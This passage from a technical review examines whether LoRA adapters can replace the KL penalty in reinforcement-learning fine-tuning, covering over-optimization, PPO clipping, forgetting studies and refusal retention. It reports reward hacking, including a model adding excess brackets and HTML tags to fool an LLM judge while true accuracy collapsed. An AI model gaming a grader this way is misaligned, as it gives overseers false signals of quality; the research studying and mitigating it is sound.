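where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope is a − b log d − b, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, it peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting level at about 55. These divergences are for whole responses. For comparison, 0.12 per token over a 170-token answer comes to about 20.

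When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". At any given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher trained reward but no higher true reward, so a developer watching only the trained reward would have overestimated the penalty's benefit. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings.

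If that finding holds, an adapter could match the penalty just by leaving the model at a good point on the curve when training ends. To protect better than early stopping, it would have to raise the curve's peak true reward. Slowing the growth in divergence is not enough, because a longer run can reach the same divergence.

The number of trainable weights also seemed to have little effect on over-optimization. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between true and trained reward. This is some evidence against the idea that fewer trainable weights mean less exploitation, although a small model differs from a small adapter on a large model. Larger reward models and more preference data did reduce over-optimization.

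Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 for n = 1,000. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than this both to improve the true reward and to over-optimize. The same problem presumably affects comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, so a lower divergence under LoRA does not by itself mean less over-optimization.

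### Clipping as a second brake

PPO also limits change in a way that stays active when the KL penalty is zero. A snapshot of the model writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm then makes several updates on that batch. For each token y, it computes the ratio

ρ = π(y) / π_old(y),

where π_old is the snapshot. It then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ).

Here A is the advantage, which is positive if the response scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative.

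Clipping limits how fast the model changes, but it doesn't keep the model close to a fixed reference point. Suppose again that a model answers a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time, and a bad reward favors that answer. Clipping stops the reward from pushing the probability of "Sure" higher once it reaches 1.2%. But the next batch uses a new snapshot, so the limit rises to 1.44%, and after 21 such batches the probability exceeds 40%.

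Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that the ratio is also a crude measure of change. When a token goes from a probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, although almost no probability has moved. If the reward penalizes "Sorry", one batch could cut the refusal probability from 99% to 80% without triggering the clip, because the ratio would be 0.81, which is inside the usual limits. The KL divergence between the old and new models, taken in the penalty's direction, would be small for the rare token but 0.43 in the two-token refusal example. Yao and colleagues propose penalizing the absolute change in a token's probability instead.

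Gao and colleagues note that clipping still indirectly makes divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. It also seems to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though they say they do not know why. An experiment "without KL" can therefore still include a substantial limit on divergence, so the remaining stability should not all be attributed to LoRA.

In some tasks, clipping is not enough to replace the KL penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to reverse short sequences, rewarding it only when the whole answer was correct. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Removing the KL penalty raised the error rate from 14.5% to 66.6% for seven-token sequences and from 27.6% to 92.5%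 for eight-token sequences. The penalty measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model rather than from a fixed reference model, so the result shows that a penalty can make learning more stable but gives little evidence about whether it preserves what a model could do before training.

### The missing comparison

In a July 2026 workshop paper, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues ran the comparison that Sun and colleagues could not. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA, each with and without a KL penalty. The reward gave points for the correct answer and for the right format.

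| Training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | About 3.0 | About 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |

The figures are the average reward near the end of 300 training steps. Throughout training, both LoRA runs had about a tenth of the divergence of the corresponding full fine-tuning runs. The KL penalty lowered the divergence only modestly. One would expect this pattern if LoRA regularizes implicitly.

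Another possible explanation is the learning rate. The paper reports one rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and no separate rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines warns that LoRA needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, and that people often mistakenly keep the same rate when they switch to LoRA. Hugging Face engineers used 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning when they reproduced Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning results on a 3-billion-parameter model. By that standard, Rottman and colleagues trained LoRA at half the suitable rate and full fine-tuning at five times the suitable rate. Full fine-tuning may have collapsed because its steps were too large, and LoRA may have stayed close to the reference model because its steps were small. This could also explain why full fine-tuning earned a lower reward even with the penalty.

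Other experiments also show that full fine-tuning without a KL penalty does not generally collapse. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model without a KL term, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 44.9%. Rottman and colleagues observed collapse in one model with one random seed, and it may be specific to their settings.

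The collapse also differs from over-optimization, because the trained reward itself fell to zero. Preventing such a collapse keeps training stable, but the model could still exploit a flawed reward. The four runs therefore nominally fill the gap in Sun and colleagues' design, but they don't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning at suitable learning rates, or when the reward has a flaw to exploit.

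Rottman and colleagues ran broader LoRA experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, at ranks from 4 to 128. Averaged over ranks, removing the KL penalty changed accuracy by between −0.04 and +1.49 points on GSM8K and by less than 0.2 points on a harder mathematics test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average change ranged from −0.68 to +2.19 points, but individual runs differed by far more. The running times in their tables imply that removing the penalty saved 5% to 11% of training time.

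Divergence rose with rank in all three model families, and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. This suggests that the rank limit restrains the model, but larger updates may also have contributed. The paper does not report the LoRA scale α, which many projects raise along with the rank, and a higher α would make the updates larger. Thinking Machines found that, with a fixed α, learning curves at the start of training were the same regardless of rank.

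The theory in the paper gives only weak support. Its theorem covers a single layer and bounds the divergence by an expression that depends on the rank r through

(2√r + √d + √k)²,

where d and k are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, raising the rank from 4 to 128 increases this factor by only 43%. The factor also appears in an exponent, so the bound could rise tenfold, but only once it is in the hundreds and rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that both adapter matrices start with random values, whereas standard LoRA sets one of them to zero. Rottman and colleagues themselves present the theorem as a source of intuition and not as a prediction for real models.

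### How much a small rank holds back

The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* suggest that low rank alone does little to restrain fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and no KL term. At the best learning rate tried for each method, LoRA reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. On a larger and harder dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned at almost the same pace with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning. Both kinds of training also produced longer reasoning in which the model backtracked and checked its work.

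Thinking Machines explains this by comparing the information that training provides with the amount the adapter can store. In this kind of reinforcement learning, each response receives a single score, which provides roughly one bit if responses are only marked right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and other research suggests that a network can store around 2 bits per parameter. The adapter would therefore be able to store about 6 million bits, many times more than the training provides.

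The same count suggests that even rank 1 has enough capacity to learn an exploit. A habit such as flattering the user or using a format that the grader rewards probably takes far fewer bits to learn than better mathematics does.

Two models trained by different methods can earn the same reward and still differ on prompts outside the training set, and LoRA may forget less even when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured learning on the task but not divergence from the reference model, so its results do not show whether LoRA forgets less. It found that LoRA performs well over a wider range of learning rates, which makes a badly chosen rate less harmful. Some of the stability that people attribute to regularization may come from this tolerance.

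Yin and colleagues dispute the rank-1 result. They compared more than a dozen parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, using a reward for correct mathematics answers and no KL penalty.

| Method, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
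| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 0.2% |

The rank-1 adapter gained nothing on average, and the paper concludes that learning to reason needs a minimum amount of trainable capacity. Several details weaken that conclusion. The highest learning rate in the comparison was 10⁻⁵, while Thinking Machines searched for the best rate for each method. Rank 16 also beat rank 32, which suggests that differences of about a point are partly noise. The paper lists the rank-1 adapter as 0.0015% of the model's parameters, but scaling its rank-32 adapter (1.55%) down to rank 1 would give about 0.05%. Either the 0.0015% figure is wrong or the rank-1 run adapted far fewer matrices.

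Even if Yin and colleagues are right, limiting the rank would not be an attractive safety measure. Their rank-1 model stayed at its starting score because it failed to learn the task. A useful regularizer has to block unwanted changes more than wanted ones, and these experiments don't show that a low rank does this.

PiSSA provides stronger evidence against the idea that low rank prevents collapse. This form of LoRA starts the adapter from the strongest directions in the original weight matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. Its score fell almost to zero, even though it had the same rank and scale as the ordinary LoRA run. MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, fell to 18.0%. Yin and colleagues attribute both failures to updates along the strongest directions of the original weights. DoRA, which trains the length of each weight vector separately from its direction, did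 better than full fine-tuning. But on a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA scored 55.0% and ordinary LoRA 54.8%, so its advantage may not last as models grow.

*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) raises further doubt about whether the rank limit restrains reinforcement learning at all. The paper tracked the effective rank of adapters, a measure of how many directions carry most of an update, and found that this rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning at every learning rate tested. If training concentrates its changes in fewer directions anyway, a cap of 16 or 32 directions may exclude few that it would have used.

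### Rewards that a model can exploit

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasons largely unrelated to adapters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 2025 models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, removed it because two GPUs could not hold both the model in training and a reference copy. LoRA can ease this memory problem while keeping the penalty, since switching off the adapter recovers the reference model.

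Lambert writes that training with rewards from answer-checking programs may go through the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times, compared with once or twice in standard instruction tuning. Whether it is safe to drop the KL penalty then depends heavily on whether the reward has flaws the model can exploit.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly by training Qwen models on the same mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the model's answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was shown the correct answer and graded the model's answer from 1 to 5. They appear to have trained all the weights. The table gives true accuracy on GSM8K for both kinds of reward.

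| Regularization | 0.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, program | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When the program graded answers, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. When the judge graded them, removing the penalty left the larger model's accuracy at 1.9%, far below where it started. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The smaller model had learned to add excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which disrupted the judge's scoring. The smaller model's figures are averages of three runs, but the larger model appears to have had only one run per setting, so its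 exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the result.

Equal scores without a penalty are therefore weak evidence of protection. Rottman and colleagues, Thinking Machines, and Yin and colleagues all rewarded answers that a program could check. In the program columns of the table, a model trained with neither a penalty nor an adapter also does fine. A LoRA run that does equally well under those conditions shows that LoRA can learn the task, but it doesn't test whether LoRA prevents the problem the penalty is meant to solve.

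Even when a program assigns the reward, a model can exploit it to some extent. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model without regularization on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth of question categories rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps. It then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest categories continued to improve. The model was collecting more reward from problems it could already mostly solve, a shift that the total reward would not show.

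They also trained Qwen models on AlpacaFarm, the source of Sun and colleagues' data, using a learned reward model.

| Regularization | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. Removing the KL penalty lowered them by 4 to 9 points, whereas Sun and colleagues saw no loss when they removed it from a LoRA run. This contrast is the best support so far for the idea that LoRA partly substitutes for the penalty, but it is indirect because the two experiments differ in their models, reward models, judges and length of training.

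The same results conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping. All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training, so if the penalty only stopped a run at a good point, the unpenalized runs should have done about as well as the penalized ones. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each regularizer and the unregularized runs had no strength to tune. Still, Gao and colleagues' finding seems not to hold here, and they had warned that it might depend on hyperparameters.

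Gradient regularization, which did best in both tables, does not keep the model close to its starting point. It maximizes

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the average trained reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights θ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term steers training away from places where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that an exploit often depends on exact details, such as a particular pattern of brackets, while a good answer keeps its score when the details vary. To estimate the extra term, the method takes a tiny step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and measures how much it has changed. In one experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

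Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor an exploit that works across a broad range of answers, and could even make the problem worse. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The objective doesn't refer to the reference model, so the method gives no direct reason to expect that old behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, will survive.

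A related experiment separates the effects of the training path and of distance from the starting model. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i rounds the ideal solution is the same as with the original reference and a weaker penalty of β/i. Yet on a summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no fixed penalty strength matched. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank late in each round, along with the reward model's errors on the current responses. Resets made almost no difference in the largest Qwen model they tested on this task.

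An implicit restraint can thus improve true quality while allowing more movement from the starting point, and LoRA might have a similar benefit. Repeating the judge experiment with an adapter and no penalty would test this directly. The run would need a learning rate suited to LoRA and enough training to match the judge scores of full fine-tuning. The larger model's true accuracy should stay near 55.5% if the adapter can replace the penalty, but eventually fall toward 1.9% if the adapter only slows the model's drift.

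## Experiments on what adapters preserve of the original model

The reward experiments mostly measure how well a model learns its new task. Much of the work on what happens to its other abilities starts from one comparison. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama-2-7B base model on programming and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

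### The founding comparison

Biderman and colleagues used two kinds of training data for each subject. The first was raw text, up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The second was a much smaller set of questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, which the model went through up to 16 times. They applied LoRA to all the main weight matrices at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

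They measured learning with GSM8K and with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A lower average means more forgetting.

| Training data | Task score, full | Task score, LoRA | Old abilities, full | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
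| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

Each task score is the best that the method reached, and the scores for old abilities can come from a different checkpoint, so the scores in a row may not all come from the same pair of models. The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except for the 50.9%, which is for rank 64. After training on code, LoRA scored 7 to 10 points higher on old abilities than full fine-tuning did, but after training on mathematics the difference was less than a point. Lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. After four passes through the code questions, rank 16 had reached only 35.8% on HumanEval and rank 64 had reached 41.7%.

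On the code questions, models fully fine-tuned with weight decay or attention dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, learned and forgot about as much as models fully fine-tuned without them. Weight decay made the longest runs worse. Rank-256 LoRA learned as much as these models and forgot much less. However, neither weight decay nor dropout penalizes departure from the original model, so L2-SP or a KL penalty would have been a harder test for LoRA.

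Biderman and colleagues also sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning produced fewer than the original model, and LoRA fell between the two, for both correct and incorrect solutions. This fits Sun and colleagues' conjecture that LoRA acts somewhat like a KL penalty. The measure is crude, however, because it treats two programs that differ only in formatting as distinct.

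To see why LoRA fell behind on raw text, Biderman and colleagues took the weight changes from full fine-tuning on the code data and counted how many independent directions accounted for 90% of each change. Even the earliest checkpoint, at 0.25 billion tokens, needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank allows, and the number grew with further training. That may explain the gap, but it doesn't prove that learning the task requires so many directions, because, as they note, a low-rank solution could exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it.

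### Forgetting at equal learning

A model that changes less will usually forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting for every checkpoint and found that the better method depended on the training data. On the code questions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On raw code, LoRA also forgot less at every score it could reach, but it needed more data to reach the same score. On raw mathematical text, the two methods forgot roughly the same amount at a given score, until full fine-tuning went on to learn more with no extra forgetting. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off throughout. LoRA therefore forgets less partly because it learns less, and in mathematics this may explain nearly all of the difference.

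Later comparisons are just as mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older model, on several language tasks in turn. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%) because LoRA had learned less to begin with.

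*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot similar amounts on four datasets. On the medical dataset, the two methods also learned about equally. With full fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer 191 new questions and lost 264 that it had previously answered correctly. With LoRA, it learned 193 and lost 286. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), however, finds that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well. LoRA forgot more only at large learning rates, where it had added many new dominant directions to the weight matrices.

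The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at the rate that gave each its best task score. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) kept the checkpoints from a range of rates. They pretrained the small model GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on mathematics, code and general instructions. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and had learned at least as much. When they kept only the best rate for each method, LoRA again learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning can also make it learn less and forget less.

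Liu and colleagues found the same on Llama-2-7B, but they used the mathematics questions on which Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly ahead. For code, where LoRA did best, Liu and colleagues have contrary evidence only from GPT-2.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four newer chat models on 5,000 synthetic news articles that changed facts about the world. The table shows the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

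| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

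LoRA did far better than full fine-tuning at the original learning rate, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate (fifth row) preserved slightly more than LoRA and learned slightly more. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern in all four columns. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, LoRA learned as many new facts as full fine-tuning at its best rate and kept much more of the model's mathematics and code. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to LoRA, which ran at the rate chosen for full fine-tuning, probably too low for an adapter.

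### The learning rate and the optimizer

A lower learning rate can preserve more of the original model even when the model fits the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of about a billion parameters each on dialogue data at several learning rates, then compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Higher rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the models' internal representations further from where they had started.

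Rofin and colleagues then found that, along a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. For example, if a step of length s shifts the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.95 per unit of shift, but a step of 1 lowers it by only 0.5. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss while shifting the representations less. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports the same benefit from low learning rates in tiny models that learned English and then Spanish, with diminishing returns as the rate fell further.

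The optimizer also affects how much the model forgets. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW, the usual choice, and once with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update over nearly all the directions of a weight matrix. In both cases, fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. With plain gradient descent, the model learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot considerably more for the same amount of learning.

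Their explanation approximates the damage that a weight change ΔW does in one layer as

½ E[ ‖ΔW x‖² ],

where x is what the layer receives when the model reads pretraining text. A change does no harm if it only multiplies inputs that are zero on such text. AdamW produces models whose layers receive sparser inputs than Muon's do, and the theory holds that updates from the same optimizer suit those inputs best. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the matching optimizer forgets at most a constant factor more than the best alternative. The constant could be large, so the theorem does not show that the matching optimizer must win. It doesn't cover LoRA either. They argue only in a remark that an adapter's structure cannot fit the best form of update.

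### The number of trainable weights

Adapters of similar size can forget very different amounts, which suggests that training fewer weights is not all that protects the original model. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six kinds of adapter with roughly matched sizes, using three random seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each, and measured forgetting by the rise in the model's loss on encyclopedia text. After training on code, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.014 with DoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA. PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on one programming test and 0.9 lower on another, so learning more does not obviously explain why it forgot about four times as much.

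Ordinary LoRA forgot least in both code comparisons and in four of the six mathematics comparisons. This is decent evidence that its design preserves more of the original model than rival adapters, although Li and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning. The learning rate could still change the ranking. For the smallest adapters on a Qwen model, the tuning procedure chose a high rate for LoRA, and it then forgot the most of the six methods.

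Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented tuning both the new method and its main baseline over at least three learning rates, using separate validation data. Many published claims about which adapter forgets less may therefore reflect the learning rate.

Rank has no consistent effect on the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that raising it mostly moved a model along the trade-off curve, so that it learned more and forgot more. In Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off, the opposite of what one would expect if limiting rank protected old abilities.

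An adapter can also be trained with an explicit penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that LoRA's scores outside the new task still fell substantially, and that a penalty restraining the adapter most in the directions important for older data recovered about 4 points.

### Who wrote the training responses

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning responses that the model in training has just written. In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this is why it forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Another possible explanation was that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. They compared four algorithms on science questions, one for each combination of using or not using on-policy data and wrong answers. The two on-policy algorithms reached the same accuracy as the others with less forgetting and a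 smaller KL divergence, and using wrong answers made little difference. None of their reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty.

A small example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the two correct ones at 75% and 25%, a divergence of 0.92 from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution containing only correct answers is closer. Training on a supervised dataset that always gives the second answer also leads to perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 2.30.

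They also found that every algorithm changed the weights at full rank, so the rank of the update could not explain why some runs forgot more. In their toy network, a weight distance based on the Fisher matrix for the old task explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence on the new task explained 96%. Even in a toy network, the quadratic theory of small weight changes evidently leaves much of the forgetting unexplained.

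Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty hardly changed the trade-off, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

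Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting.

KL divergence on the new task does not fully explain these results. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned MMLU from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 39 and performance on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. When it learned from a larger model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 48, but performance fell less, by 28.9 points. Because of such cases, the overall correlation that Chen and colleagues found was moderate, at 0.52. Padmanabhan and colleagues found correlations from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the training data and the ability tested.

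Measuring the divergence on the old task instead makes a firm guarantee possible. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the average of a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence from the old model to the new one. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a loss of at most 0.1. But measuring it requires prompts for every ability worth keeping, a requirement Shenfeld and colleagues hoped to avoid.

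On-policy training can still cause forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with an old and a new group of outputs, that on-policy training puts almost no pressure on the old group if the two are well separated. But in a similar simulation, Chen and colleagues found that it caused forgetting when the new behavior was far from anything the model already produced. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can also make a model lose solutions to problems within the task it is being trained on, and that replaying earlier successes preserves more of them.

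DiSC, a method from Padmanabhan and colleagues that also appears in the table above, uses no adapter. A frozen copy of the model reads the start of an article and predicts the next sentence, and the model being trained learns to match those predictions without seeing the start. DiSC learned more than full fine-tuning and preserved about as much of the original model as LoRA.

These experiments suggest that the source of the training targets matters most, followed by the learning rate. The optimizer has a clear effect in small models. The evidence is weakest for the number of trainable weights, which mainly determines how much a model learns. This ranking is tentative because the experiments use different models and tasks, and none of them tests adapters with on-policy data across a range of learning rates.

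### Abilities and refusals

None of these scores shows that a model still refuses harmful requests. HellaSwag and GSM8K measure capability, and a model can keep all of its knowledge but start helping with harmful requests. Biderman and colleagues also started from a model without instruction training, which had little refusal behavior to lose.

Fine-tuning may damage refusals more than knowledge. Refusals come largely from the training that follows pretraining (post-training), and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did most damage to the skills a model had gained at that stage, though they did not test refusals. Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.6% on following instructions before post-training and 85.3% after it, then fell to 68.1% when it learned the news articles. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose by only 5 points in post-training and fell by 3 when it learned the articles.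 Across abilities, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from fine-tuning was at least 0.83 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in small models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed an old behavior, but the information behind it lasted much longer in the models' internal representations. A model's knowledge could therefore still appear intact when tested, well after its behavior has changed.

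Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their tasks, but their main results average over all of them. After reinforcement learning on instructions, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 3.4 points across five tasks. A 17-point drop in one safety score, with no change in the other four scores, would produce the same average.

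## Measurements of low-rank and sparse changes in trained weights

Behavioral tests cover only some prompts, but the weights determine a model's answers to every prompt, so researchers also compare weights directly. They subtract the reference model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measure the size of the difference, the share of weights that changed, or the number of independent directions in the change. This can reveal changes that no test prompt triggered, but it doesn't show what those changes do. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by undoing part of a change and testing the model again.

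### Intruder dimensions

One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a strength, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The directions are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. The strongest parts come first and usually affect the layer's output the most.

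*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., NeurIPS 2025) compares the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. It computes the cosine similarity between each of the ten strongest singular vectors in a fine-tuned matrix and every singular vector of the original matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A fine-tuned vector is called an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original vector is below a chosen threshold. A vector that mixes all the original ones evenly has a low similarity to each of them, only 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions.

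They examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A LoRA run at rank 2,048 on mathematics had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

A numerical example suggests why the rank of an update matters. Suppose the strongest direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a strength of 10, and two updates each have a total size of 12 (the square root of the sum of their squared strengths). A rank-1 update puts all 12 into one direction, which can be stronger than any original direction. An update spread evenly over all 4,096 directions puts only 0.19 into each. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes less evenly than this, but still over far more directions than a typical adapter does.

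LoRA therefore makes a different kind of change to the weights than full fine-tuning does. It adds strong directions that full fine-tuning rarely produces, whereas halving a full fine-tuning update would only weaken the directions already in it.

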